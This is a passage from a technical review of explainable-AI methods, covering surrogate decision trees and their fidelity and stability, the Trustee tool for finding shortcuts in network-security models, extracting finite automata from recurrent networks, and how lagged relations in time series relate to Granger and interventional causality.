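| Surrogate | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each version had only about ten participants, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to attribute to a fidelity difference of less than one percentage point. Participants' written reasons mostly concerned race and gender. The researchers designed these surrogates to mislead, so the study doesn't measure how often ordinary fitting produces misleading ones. But a tree-growing algorithm could make the same substitution by accident, because it chooses tests only by how well they separate the outputs.

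Showing people several explanations may help. In a follow-up, six participants could explore the model in different ways, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model.

### Trees that change between runs

*Approximation Trees* measured how much surrogates change between runs, using random forests on eight data sets. For each forest, the researchers extracted 100 trees of six layers, each from a new artificial sample nine times the size of the training data. Each set of 100 contained between 70 and 100 different trees, and on five of the data sets no two were alike. Trees that differed only in a threshold counted as different, so these figures overstate how often the variables changed.

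Their own method draws more inputs until the choice of test stabilizes, using up to 500,000 inputs per split. It reduced the number of different trees to between 4 and 41. For a depression questionnaire, the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs, but for a data set on cars, the most common tree appeared in only 13. The stable and unstable trees agreed with their forests about equally often, so fidelity did not reveal the instability.

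A stable tree can still be wrong. If the income test separates the bank's outputs even slightly better than the district test, an algorithm with enough samples will choose income every time, even if the network uses district.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that local surrogates fitted with LIME can be highly stable even when their fidelity to the model is low. On a diabetes data set, the surrogate's R² with the model was 0.562 for an ordinary decision tree, 0.886 for a linear formula and 0.920 for a tree in the form of a neural network. All three types gave very similar explanations from run to run, with most similarity scores above 0.95. The paper notes that near-perfect stability often results from a surrogate's inflexibility.

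### Can people predict the model better?

A useful explanation should help people predict the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested this with 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. One network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether a film review was positive.

In one test, the students predicted the network's answers to new inputs, studied examples with explanations, and then predicted the same answers again. In another, they predicted whether a specific edit to an input would change the network's answer. The researchers balanced the questions so that students couldn't do well just by giving the true label.

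One type of explanation was an anchor, a rule that almost guarantees the network's answer whenever it applies. On the income data, students began at about 71% accuracy and gained 5.0 percentage points with anchors, but the margin of error was 8.6 points, so the true effect could have been zero. LIME's lists of weighted features raised accuracy by 11.3 points, with a margin of error of 8.8. On film reviews, anchors added only 1.7 points and LIME 1.0.

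In one example, the anchor for a positive review was the word "bittersweet". When an edit replaced that word with "teary", the anchor no longer applied, and students had no basis for predicting the new answer. A full surrogate tree would have a rule for the edited review, so these results don't settle whether whole trees help people predict a network. But they give no reason to assume that they do.

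People's ratings of an explanation aren't a good substitute for this test. The students also rated the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Di Castro and Bertini gave their tree display to five people with experience in machine learning, who read its rules correctly. Two of them spent nearly an hour with the credit-risk tree and drew many conclusions about it, but the study didn't check whether they could predict the network's answers.

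*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a study of 200 people, 99 of whom received explanations of a decision tree, warns that readers may also over-interpret details that an explanation leaves unspecified. A reader of the income tree, for example, might assume that district has no effect because the tree has no test for it.

Short rules aren't necessarily more convincing either. In a crowdsourced study that Fürnkranz reports, people found longer rules more plausible in two of four subject areas, and length made no difference in the other two. People also disliked some rules that worked well. Two rules were both good at picking out cities with a high quality of life. People accepted the rule that the city had hosted the Summer Olympics, but not the rule that it had at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000.

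### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people shouldn't use surrogates to justify high-stakes decisions. If a surrogate reproduced a model completely, nobody would need the original, so any surrogate used alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong for one case in ten, and users who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation or the model behind it. Even where the outputs match, the surrogate may use different inputs. Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and replace the original with a model that people can read.

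Rudin argues that this proposal would often sacrifice little accuracy on structured data with meaningful features, because readable models often perform about as well there as complex ones. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Understanding the results and correcting the data brought larger improvements.

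Some networks have an exactly equivalent tree, so Rudin's premise that explanations must be wrong is too strong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* also describes a method that turns any random forest into a single equivalent tree. But these trees are often too large to read, and even checking whether a smaller tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Rudin's premise therefore usually holds for the small trees that people want.

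An explanation can also avoid errors by covering fewer cases. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains positive decisions with partial rules, each of which applies only to cases where the model's answer is positive. On three credit data sets, these rules had a false positive rate of zero. LIME's explanations, used as rules in the same way, had rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%. The approach relies on knowing the model's own rules, so it would be harder to apply to a deep network.

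Rudin's point about the unknown 10% is weaker for someone who can run the network, because they can compare its output with the tree's for the case at hand and discard the tree's rule if the two differ. This check can't show whether the tree uses the same features as the network, so Rudin's objection about different features is more serious.

If a surrogate is accurate enough, it can also replace the network, as Rudin recommends. Its rules would then be the actual reasons for the predictions.

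### Trustee and the search for shortcuts

The best case for surrogates comes from using them to find faults. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, accept that explanations fitted afterwards can mislead, but consider readable models generally impractical for the complex data in their field. Their tool, Trustee, extracts a tree that a security expert can search for signs that a model has learned something irrelevant. With the recommended settings, it works as follows:

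1. Draw a random 30% of the training inputs, with the model's outputs as labels.
2. Fit a CART tree to part of this sample and test it on the rest.
3. Add the inputs on which the tree and the model disagree to the pool, so that later samples contain more of them.
4. After 50 rounds, keep the tree with the highest fidelity and prune it to the ten branches that handle the most inputs.
5. Repeat the whole process ten times and choose the tree whose predictions agree best, on average, with those of the others.

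The last step protects against choosing a tree that happens to be unrepresentative. When Jacobs and colleagues left it out and ran Trustee 50 times on one task, a few of the trees agreed with the others on only about 80% of inputs.

A published network separated ordinary internet traffic from traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts it. The network's input was the first 784 bytes of each recording, and its reported precision and recall were at least 99.9%. From this network, Trustee produced a tree with just three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, that matched all the network's answers on the test set.

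The tree's use of these bytes exposed a difference in how people had prepared the files, which had nothing to do with encryption. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the ordinary recordings had, so the same position held different kinds of information. For example, byte 49 usually gave the transmission protocol in a VPN recording and part of a device's hardware address in an ordinary one.

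Jacobs and colleagues then altered bytes in the test recordings to see whether the network relied on them. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well the network's predictions match the true labels.

| Altered bytes | Network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes the tree used made no difference to the network's performance. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified all the VPN recordings. The tree had perfect fidelity on the test set and correctly pointed to a shortcut in the headers, but the network did not need the bytes the tree used. The network's performance dropped after larger changes, which supports the idea that it used other header bytes, although recordings with so many altered bytes may also have been too unusual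 for it to classify.

A second case shows that agreement can disappear on new inputs. A random forest detected Heartbleed attacks, which trick a server into revealing the contents of its memory, and Trustee's tree had a fidelity of 0.99. The tree recognised these attacks by the large size of the server's replies. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with similar reply sizes but closed each connection after the stolen data arrived. The forest missed all 1,000. The tree's size test should still have caught them, so its fidelity on the new attacks was presumably close to zero.

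Trustee also raised doubts about a model that used 4,480 features, each a single bit of the traffic, to identify attacks with an F1 score of 0.999. The tree's main tests were on a field that differed between the computers used for attacks and those used for normal traffic. On traffic from a university campus, the model's average F1 score was 0.282.

Jacobs and colleagues consider one confirmed shortcut enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but they don't take the absence of an obvious shortcut in the tree as proof that the model is sound. Much of Rudin's criticism of surrogates doesn't apply to this use, because the tree only has to suggest what to test. The evidence against the VPN network came from the file formats and the altered recordings as well as from the tree.

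In a January 2025 editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, the same group (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues) reports that it has now examined nine models from eight published papers and found none of them credible. They looked for papers with nearly perfect scores and reproducible results, so the sample isn't representative of the field. They agree with much of Rudin's reasoning, but point out that experts on computer networks often can't agree on which features a readable model should use.

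They also suggest that experts could learn from extracted trees. A rule that looks suspicious at first might describe a real pattern the experts didn't know about. The experts would have to confirm the pattern in other data, and to credit the network with finding it, they would also have to check that the network uses the inputs in the rule.

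## How rules express delay, order and memory

The trees in the tree regularization experiments could not express delays because they had no past values to test. The simplest remedy is to flatten the window by giving the tree every past value as a separate input. Five hourly series and a 24-hour window produce 120 inputs, with names such as "rain, two hours ago". The tree can then express the two-hour rain rule with one test.

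An ordinary tree can therefore express fixed delays easily. Comparisons between values at different times are harder to express, and so is the order of events when their times aren't fixed.

### Comparing two moments

The recorded river level rose over the last hour if the current level $y$ is greater than the previous level $x$. On a plot of $y$ against $x$, the boundary of this rule is the diagonal $y = x$. An ordinary tree, which compares one variable with a fixed threshold at each split, can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

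One way to build the staircase is to divide the range of $x$ into $m$ equal strips and, within each strip, predict "rose" if $y$ is above the strip's midpoint. The tree is then wrong only in two small triangles per strip, whose shorter sides have length $1/(2m)$. The share of wrong predictions is

$$m \times 2 \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2m}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4m}.$$

Each strip needs two leaves. Five strips, or 10 leaves, give 95% fidelity, and 25 strips, or 50 leaves, give 99%.

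This problem is worse in real series, because successive values are usually close together (autocorrelation). Suppose the level changes by at most 0.1 from one hour to the next, with every change in that range equally likely. All the data then lie near the diagonal, where the staircase's errors occur. If we ignore the ends of the range, the error becomes $1.25/m$ for five or more strips. The 10-leaf tree is wrong 25% of the time instead of 5%, and 99% fidelity requires 250 leaves.

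A single test on the difference, $y - x > 0$, is exact in both cases. An engineer can add the difference to the tree's inputs, but a window of 24 values contains 276 pairs, so adding every difference for every series makes the list of inputs very long. Choosing only a few differences requires some idea of which comparisons matter.

### A rule that greedy fitting misses

Sometimes an ordinary tree can express a rule briefly, but the fitting algorithm fails to find it. Suppose a sluice gate is either open or closed, and a network predicts an alarm whenever the gate's position has changed since the previous hour. A tree needs only three tests to express this rule, one on the gate's previous position and one on its current position in each branch.

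If the four combinations of previous and current position are equally common, the gate has moved in half of all cases, so the Gini impurity at the start is 0.5. After a split on the previous position, the gate has still moved in half the cases on each side, so the impurity stays at 0.5 and the gain is zero. A split on the current position has no gain either, although after either split, a second split on the other position would separate the cases perfectly.

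CART may therefore stop immediately, or split on an unrelated input that happens to have a small gain in the sample. This is a two-input version of the odd-number problem that C4.5 failed on. The greedy search causes the failure, since the three-test tree is exact. Adding an input for "gate moved" would also solve the problem.

### Order without fixed times

Now suppose the network predicts a flood if heavy rain (A) occurs at some point in ten hours and the gate opens (B) at some later point. In a flattened window, a rule has to name the hours: "A at hour 1 and B at hour 2", "A at hour 1 and B at hour 3", and so on. There are

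$$\frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45$$

such pairs, and a plain list of rules needs one conjunction for each.

No shorter list of rules would be correct. Consider the 45 histories in which A and B each happen exactly once, in the right order. Any two of these histories share at most one event at the same hour. A rule that covered both could therefore require at most that one event, so it would also predict a flood when only A or only B had happened. Every path in a tree is a rule of this kind, so an exact tree needs at least 45 paths that end in "flood". For a window of 100 hours, it needs at least 4,950.

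### Tests on a whole stretch of time

Temporal logic shortens such lists with operators that let a single test refer to many time steps. "Eventually", written F, is true if a condition holds at some step, and "globally", written G, is true if it holds at every step. An ordinary tree needs up to ten tests to determine whether rain exceeded 5 mm at any point in ten hours, while a tree that uses temporal logic needs only the test F(rain > 5).

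Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, built trees that use these tests. The user first writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines which expressions the tree may use. At each node, a search algorithm then looks for a good expression. Their most successful version used genetic programming, a kind of genetic algorithm, and favoured expressions with low scores on

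$$f(e) = w_1 I_G + w_2 N_e.$$

$I_G$ is the summed Gini impurity of the two groups that expression $e$ produces, $N_e$ is the size of $e$, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the balance between a clean split and a short test.

They tested the method on recordings from instrumented gloves worn by people signing eight words of Australian Sign Language, and on 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, 863 of which ended in a near collision. The ordinary tree and the random forest received flattened recordings. The F1 score is an average over the two outcomes.

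| Model | Signs, accuracy | Aircraft, accuracy | Aircraft, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with temporal logic | 98.7% | 95.9% | 0.878 |
| Ordinary tree | 75.9% | 93.8% | 0.804 |
| Random forest | 98.4% | 92.5% | 0.613 |

People sign at different speeds, so the same movement can appear at different time steps, and a test on one fixed step often misses it. The random forest did almost as well as the temporal-logic tree on the signs, so the flattened recordings contained the necessary information, but a single tree with at most six tests per path could not use it well. The temporal-logic tests were short, averaging 3.6 symbols. One identified the word "different" by whether the right palm ever faced upwards.

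On the aircraft data, a model that always predicted "no near collision" would be right 91.4% of the time, so the F1 scores are more informative than the accuracies. Lee and colleagues fitted their trees to true labels, but the same algorithm could fit them to a network's outputs instead.

In these experiments F and G always covered the whole recording. If events A and B both occur, F(A) and F(B) are true whichever comes first, so the trees could express that an event happened at some point but not that B came after A. Lee and colleagues suggest a richer logic with time limits. It could express the order and the delay in one test, but the search would have more expressions to consider.

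In *Learning Temporal Rules from Noisy Time-Series Data*, Samel, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built rules from the order of events. Their method estimates when each event starts and ends, then scores whether one event came before, during or after another. For "before", the score is the start of the later event minus the end of the earlier one. The method learns which of these relations predict a label and combines them into a rule.

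The researchers tested the rule-based model on artificial videos of moving objects, where 301 known rules determined the labels. The model ranked the correct rule first for 91% of the labels, compared with 27% for a version that only counted how often relations and labels occurred together. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, predicted the labels slightly better than the rule-based model, with a mean average precision of 0.75 against 0.69, but the rules read from it were almost never correct. When the researchers made labels rarer, reducing the average from 53 per video to 10, the LSTM's precision fell to 0.27 and the rule-based model's to 0.42.

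Hospital records were much harder. With 82 events and three relations, there are 20,172 possible statements about a pair of events and about 203 million ways to combine two of them. For 2,023 patients with sepsis, doctors judged only 3 of the 50 highest-ranked rules relevant. Samel and colleagues learned their rules from data, not from a trained network. The rules give the order of events but not the length of the delay, so "rain before flood" could mean two hours or two weeks.

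### Trees with a memory

All the methods described so far need a window or a complete recording, and a test cannot use anything that happened before the window began. Recurrent networks avoid this limit by carrying information forward in a hidden state, and a tree can have a memory too.

Marton and Schneider (2025), in *Decision Trees That Remember*, introduced ReMeDe trees, in which a test may concern either the current input or a stored number. Each leaf contains an output and an instruction for updating the memory. In one task, the first value in a sequence is positive or negative, several values near zero follow, and then a trigger value of 1 appears. At the trigger, the tree must output the sign of the first value. This tree solves the task, starting with a memory of 0:

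```
input above 0.5?
├── no:  memory equal to 0?
│        ├── yes: output 0, and store the sign of the input
│        └── no:  output 0, and leave the memory unchanged
└── yes: memory below 0?
         ├── yes: output −1
         └── no:  output 1
```

For the sequence −0.3, 0, 0, 0, 1, the first step stores −1. The zeros leave the stored value unchanged, and the tree outputs −1 at the trigger. The same tree works if the trigger comes after a thousand zeros.

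A greedy algorithm can't grow this tree easily, because storing the sign has no benefit until several steps later. Marton and Schneider instead fix the tree's maximum depth and adjust all its tests and updates together by gradient descent. The update at leaf $j$ is

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + g_j \tanh(W_j x_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the memory, $x_t$ the input, $W_j$ a set of learned weights, and $g_j$ a switch for each stored number that is either 0 or 1. When the switch is 0, the stored number stays the same.

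On five artificial tasks with 10,000 sequences each, ReMeDe trees reached 100% accuracy in every run, as did LSTMs. With redundant branches removed, the trees averaged between 20 and 44 nodes. But in four of the tasks the trigger came within about seven steps of the first value, so an ordinary tree with an eight-step window could have contained the answer. Marton and Schneider leave out that comparison, arguing that they could always make the delay longer than the window. Their experiments show that gradient descent can train such a tree on simple problems, but include no real time series.

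A memory also makes individual rules harder to read. The condition "if rain two hours ago was above 5 mm" is clear by itself, but one learned ReMeDe tree begins by testing whether the memory is below −0.23. A reader can interpret that number only by working out which earlier inputs could have produced it.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a simpler rule system with memory. It has a fixed set of states, including one starting state. For each state and input symbol, a rule determines the next state. Some states count as "accept" and the others as "reject". The automaton below processes one symbol per day, wet or dry, and rejects any record that contains three dry days in a row.

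| Current state | After a dry day | After a wet day | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dry days just now | One dry day | No dry days just now | accept |
| One dry day | Two dry days | No dry days just now | accept |
| Two dry days | Drought | No dry days just now | accept |
| Drought | Drought | Drought | reject |

Each entry is an if-then rule, such as "if the state is 'two dry days' and today is dry, go to 'drought'". These eight rules cover records of any length. The exact tree of a recurrent network, by contrast, needs new levels for every time step.

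Automata and window trees have nearly opposite strengths. The table below gives the smallest exact size of each for four statements about yes-or-no events.

| Statement | Tree over a ten-step window | Automaton over a series of any length |
|---|---|---|
| A happened exactly ten steps before the step to forecast | 1 test | 1,024 states |
| A has happened | 10 tests | 2 states |
| A has happened, and B later | at least 45 paths to "yes" | 3 states |
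| A has happened an even number of times | 1,024 leaves | 2 states |

An automaton that makes a forecast at every step needs many states to track an exact delay. If the delay is ten steps, whether A happened on each of the last ten steps will matter for one of the next ten forecasts, so the automaton needs a separate state for each of the $2^{10}$ possible patterns. Tracking order takes only three states, "no A yet", "A but no B since" and "A then B", however long the series is.

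### Extracting automata by clustering

Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since the early 1990s. The usual test is a set of seven artificial languages called the Tomita grammars. Each is a rule about strings of 0s and 1s, and the network learns to classify strings by whether they obey it. The fourth grammar forbids "000", so it is the same rule as in the drought example if 0 stands for a dry day. The fifth requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Because the correct automaton is known for each grammar, researchers can check whether they have recovered it.

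Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this procedure:

1. Run many strings through the trained network and record its hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group similar hidden states into $K$ clusters, and treat each cluster as one state of the automaton.
3. For each cluster and symbol, count which cluster the network moves to next, and keep the most frequent move.
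4. Merge states that behave identically.

For each grammar, they trained ten networks from different starting values and tried every $K$ from 3 to 15, which gave 130 extractions per grammar. On average, 75% of the extractions produced a fully accurate automaton, with a range of 50% to 100% across the grammars. Many failures came from small values of $K$, which gave too few clusters for the automaton's states.

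Some of the automata classified long strings much better than their networks. One network for the fourth grammar was perfect on strings of up to 15 symbols but classified only about 1% of strings of 200 symbols correctly. The automaton extracted from it classified all of the 200-symbol strings correctly. Because each string has only two possible answers, the automaton and the network agreed on only about 1% of these strings. The automaton is therefore useful as a replacement for the network, but almost completely wrong as an explanation of how the network treats long strings.

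Whether clustering recovers the correct automaton also depends on the type of network. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), all the networks were perfect on their training data, but clustering recovered correct automata for the fifth and sixth grammars only from two types that multiply the input by the hidden state. It failed on LSTMs and on GRUs, the type used in tree regularization. Wang and colleagues suggest that LSTMs and GRUs may not keep different states far enough apart for clustering by distance to separate them.

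### Extracting automata by asking questions

Another approach defines states by what the network does next rather than by where its hidden states lie. In the drought example, we can test whether "0" and "00" lead to the same state by adding another 0 to both. The network accepts "00" and rejects "000", so the two original strings must lead to different states. The L* algorithm, from 1987, builds an automaton from such comparisons. It needs a teacher that can classify any string. When L* proposes an automaton, the teacher must also either approve it or return a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

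Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher. Classifying a string only requires running the network. Finding a counterexample is harder because there are infinitely many strings, so they search for one as follows:

1. Divide the network's hidden states into a few large regions, and use the moves between regions as a second, rough automaton.
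2. Compare the rough automaton with the one that L* proposed until they conflict.
3. Run the network on the strings involved.
4. If the proposed automaton is wrong, return the string to L*, which adds to its automaton. If the rough one is wrong, divide the region that caused the mistake and compare again.
5. Stop when the two automata agree or the time runs out.

The regions only help to find counterexamples. Every state in the final automaton is there because some real string required it, so a poor division of the hidden states can't add unnecessary states to the automaton. However, the two automata could agree with each other and still differ from the network.

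The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars from GRU networks in under two seconds each, including the two for which clustering had failed on GRUs. This suggests that the clustering caused those failures, although the networks came from different experiments. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on 54 random languages with up to three symbols and recovered 36 of them exactly. An older method, which splits the range of every hidden unit in half, often produced more than 60,000 states on networks where their method found about ten.

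Counterexamples also exposed faults in the networks. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was 100% accurate on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the search soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After nearly three minutes, L* had produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could have described this network. L* also slows down when there are many symbols.

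Several later methods do as well on the Tomita grammars. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, recovered faithful automata for all seven grammars by starting with many states and merging them. Transformers have no hidden state that passes from step to step, but querying their outputs can also yield automata. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) reports the correct automaton whenever the transformer had learned the language. Parity, which depends on whether a count is odd or even, was one language the transformers failed to learn beyond their training length.

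### Turning measurements into symbols

The Tomita grammars have two symbols, while a river gauge can show any number. Someone has to divide measurements into symbols before using an automaton on them.

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, label each move between states with a range of numbers instead of a symbol. They rewrote the seven Tomita grammars for numbers between −10 and 10, with negative numbers in one class and the rest in the other. Their automata had 100% fidelity to the networks on all seven grammars. But the researchers supplied the dividing line at zero, and the languages depended only on whether each number was negative. If the division is too coarse, two sequences with the same classes may get different outputs from the network. The method can detect such conflicts in its data, and the user then has to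 try a finer division. Slimi and colleagues leave time series forecasting to future work.

An earlier project extracted automata from networks that forecast daily exchange rates. The patent *Method and apparatus for foreign exchange rate time series prediction and classification* describes how the system converted the rates into symbols. It calculated the changes in the rate and compressed large ones with a logarithm. A self-organizing map, which places similar inputs near each other on a grid, then assigned each short run of recent changes to a grid position, which served as its symbol. A recurrent network learned to predict the next change from these symbols.

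In tests on five exchange rates, the system predicted the wrong direction for the next day 47.1% of the time, or about 40% when it skipped low-confidence cases. The extracted automata were often fairly simple, and some of their rules expressed familiar ideas about markets, such as that trends continue or that rates return to their average. But these rules describe a network that was only slightly better than a coin toss across all days, so they are weak evidence about how exchange rates behave.

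### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* argues that an automaton extracted from a network may reflect the researcher's choices more than the network. It starts from the standard definition of a state, under which two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering groups hidden states that are close together, which doesn't guarantee that they lead to the same outputs.

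To show the difference, Kolen ran a small recurrent network with three hidden units and a single output, A or B, from a thousand starting points within 0.01 of a central point. After one step, all gave the same output. By the 17th step some gave A and others B, and by the 50th they had spread across the full range of the network's behaviour. A network like this will eventually separate hidden states that began in the same cluster, however small the clusters are. The extracted automaton then seems to move between states at random, although the network is deterministic.

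The kind of grammar needed to describe a process can also depend on the choice of symbols. Suppose an observer records at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs such as "rrrlll", in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. Across wheels of all speeds, the runs can be any length. No finite automaton can check that the runs match, because it would need a new state for every length, so the description requires a more powerful context-free grammar. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, even a context-free grammar is not enough, although the wheel moves in the same way.

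In the rain series, the threshold for "wet" could affect a forecast. If "wet" means more than 5 mm, the river level is high two hours after every wet hour and low otherwise. If it means more than 10 mm, the 8 mm at hour 5 counts as dry, and the symbols show no cause for the rise at hour 7. An observer might conclude that the river sometimes rises at random.

Wang and colleagues replied to Kolen with their 2017 experiments, in which the networks' starting values made little difference once $K$ was large enough, so networks trained on the Tomita grammars need not behave like Kolen's example. But those grammars are already finite-state rules, so the result may not apply to a network that forecasts a river.

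The question-based method is a better answer to the problem of nearby hidden states. L* separates two states only when it has found a continuation that leads to different outputs, which follows the definition Kolen insists on. Someone still has to choose the symbols before the first question, including what counts as wet. Some networks also have no exact finite automaton. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learned languages no finite automaton can process. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained on balanced brackets, each new automaton handled brackets nested one level deeper than the last, but any finite automaton can handle nesting only up to some fixed depth.

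Rules can therefore express delay, order and memory. Kong and colleagues' claim of "difficulties" is wrong if it refers to rules in general, but it is more accurate for the small surrogate trees they describe. When each test uses one past value, such a tree handles a fixed delay easily, but it needs dozens or hundreds of leaves for a comparison or a flexible order, and it can't use anything before its window. Differences, temporal operators and stored states remove these limits, provided someone chooses suitable ones or an algorithm finds them.

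## What makes a relation over time causal

A rule such as "if rain two hours ago was above 5 mm, predict a high river" could support any of three claims:

- The network uses the rain value, so changing that input changes the forecast.
- Past rain improves the forecast of the river level. This is Granger causality.
- Changing the rain would change the river. This is a claim about an intervention.

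### Use, forecast and intervention

We can test the first claim by editing an input and rerunning the network, as with the bank's loan applications. In the survey *Causality Learning*, Xu, Duong and colleagues (2020) describe a method that computes $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)]$, the network's average output when someone sets input $x_i$ to $\alpha$. This method does intervene, but only on the network, so setting the rain input to zero has no effect on the river.

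Granger causality concerns the recorded data. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, wrote $\sigma^2(X \mid U)$ for the error variance of the best forecast of $X$ from all past information $U$. A series $Y$ causes $X$ if

$$\sigma^2(X \mid U) < \sigma^2(X \mid U - Y),$$

which means that the forecast gets worse without the past of $Y$. Granger called the use of all the information in the universe "completely unreal", so he replaced it with a chosen set of series and restricted the forecasts to linear ones. For $d$ series and up to $K$ lags, this gives a vector autoregression:

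$$X^i_t = c_i + \sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{(k)}_{ij}\, X^j_{t-k} + \varepsilon^i_t.$$

Here $c_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon^i_t$ is the part that the past can't predict. Series $j$ Granger-causes series $i$ if at least one of the coefficients $A^{(1)}_{ij}, \dots, A^{(K)}_{ij}$ is not zero. Neural methods of causal discovery replace the sum with a network.

Claims about interventions need structural equations, which describe how each variable gets its value. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and quantifying causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, write them with lags as

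$$X^j_t = f_j\big(\mathcal{P}(X^j_t),\, \eta^j_t\big),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(X^j_t)$, the parents of $X^j_t$, are the past values that affect it directly, and $\eta^j_t$ is random noise. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave all the other equations alone. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the result is $P(X^j_t \mid do(X^i_{t-\tau}=x))$, the distribution of $X^j$ at time $t$ if something outside the system had forced $X^i$ to equal $x$ at $\tau$ steps earlier. The ordinary conditional probability $P(X^j_t \mid X^i_{t-\tau}=x)$ describes the occasions when $X^i$ happened to equal $x$, and whatever made it do so may have affected $X^j$ as well.

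An autoregression and a linear structural equation can look identical, but their coefficients mean different things. If both relate a river's level to rainfall, the coefficient on rain in the autoregression is the weight rain gets in the best forecast from the recorded series, while in the structural equation it is the amount the river would rise if someone added a millimetre of rain.

Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false:

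| Input | Network uses it | It improves the forecast | Changing it would change the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the town library, which happened to be numerous before the few floods in the training data | yes | no | no |
| Reading of an upstream gauge, which the engineers did not give to the network | no | yes | no |
| Position of a sluice gate that stayed shut throughout the records, so the engineers left it out | no | no | yes |

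The gate couldn't improve the forecast because it never moved, but a cause that does move can also fail to improve a forecast. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2022) gives an example in which two series copy each other, so that $X_t = Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t = X_{t-1}$. Changing $Y$ would change $X$ one step later. But $X_t$ always equals $X_{t-2}$, so the past of $X$ already forecasts it perfectly, and $Y$ doesn't Granger-cause $X$.

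### Chains and common drivers

Kong and colleagues want to produce a temporal causal graph, in which each arrow has a lag and stands for a direct effect. A mediated effect reaches its target only through another variable in the graph, and a common driver is a variable that affects two others. The diagrams below show a chain, which has a mediated effect, and a common driver.

```
Chain:
rain ──1 h──> upstream flow ──1 h──> town level

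Common driver:
rain ──1 h──> brook
  └────2 h──> river
```

To see which correlations they produce, suppose each variable equals its parent, if it has one, plus independent noise with variance 1. In the chain, for example, upstream flow is the rain one hour earlier plus noise, and town level is the upstream flow one hour earlier plus noise.

| Graph | Pair | Lag | Correlation | After controlling for the third variable |
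|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain, upstream flow | 1 h | 0.71 | stays above 0 |
| Chain | upstream flow, town level | 1 h | 0.82 | stays above 0 |
| Chain | rain, town level | 2 h | 0.58 | 0 |
| Common driver | rain, brook | 1 h | 0.71 | stays above 0 |
| Common driver | rain, river | 2 h | 0.71 | stays above 0 |
| Common driver | brook, river | 1 h | 0.50 | 0 |

All three pairs are correlated in both graphs, so a researcher who drew an arrow for every lagged correlation would draw one too many in each. One extra arrow would run from rain to the town level, which more rain would raise, but only through the upstream flow. The other would run from the brook to the river, even though pumping water into the brook would not affect the river.

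Granger causality excludes mediated effects by design. Once the forecast includes the upstream flow, adding earlier rain doesn't improve it, so rain doesn't Granger-cause the town level. This result is correct for a graph of direct effects, but it doesn't mean that rain has no effect on the town.

Whether an effect is direct also depends on which variables are in the graph. In an example from Yuan and Shou, yeast releases acetate, which slows the growth of bacteria. The yeast's effect on the bacteria is mediated if the graph includes acetate and direct otherwise.

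### Why time order is not enough

Granger's definition assumes that the future can't cause the past. This rules out tomorrow's flood as a cause of today's rain, but an earlier event that helps to predict a later one may still not be its cause.

One reason is hidden variables. Suppose nobody records the rain in the common-driver graph. The brook responds an hour before the river does, so its past reduces the error variance of the river forecast from 2 to 1.5, and the brook Granger-causes the river. If the forecast includes the rain, the error variance falls to 1, and adding the brook's past doesn't reduce it further. Granger warned in 1969 that "spurious causality" could arise if the chosen set of series left out relevant data.

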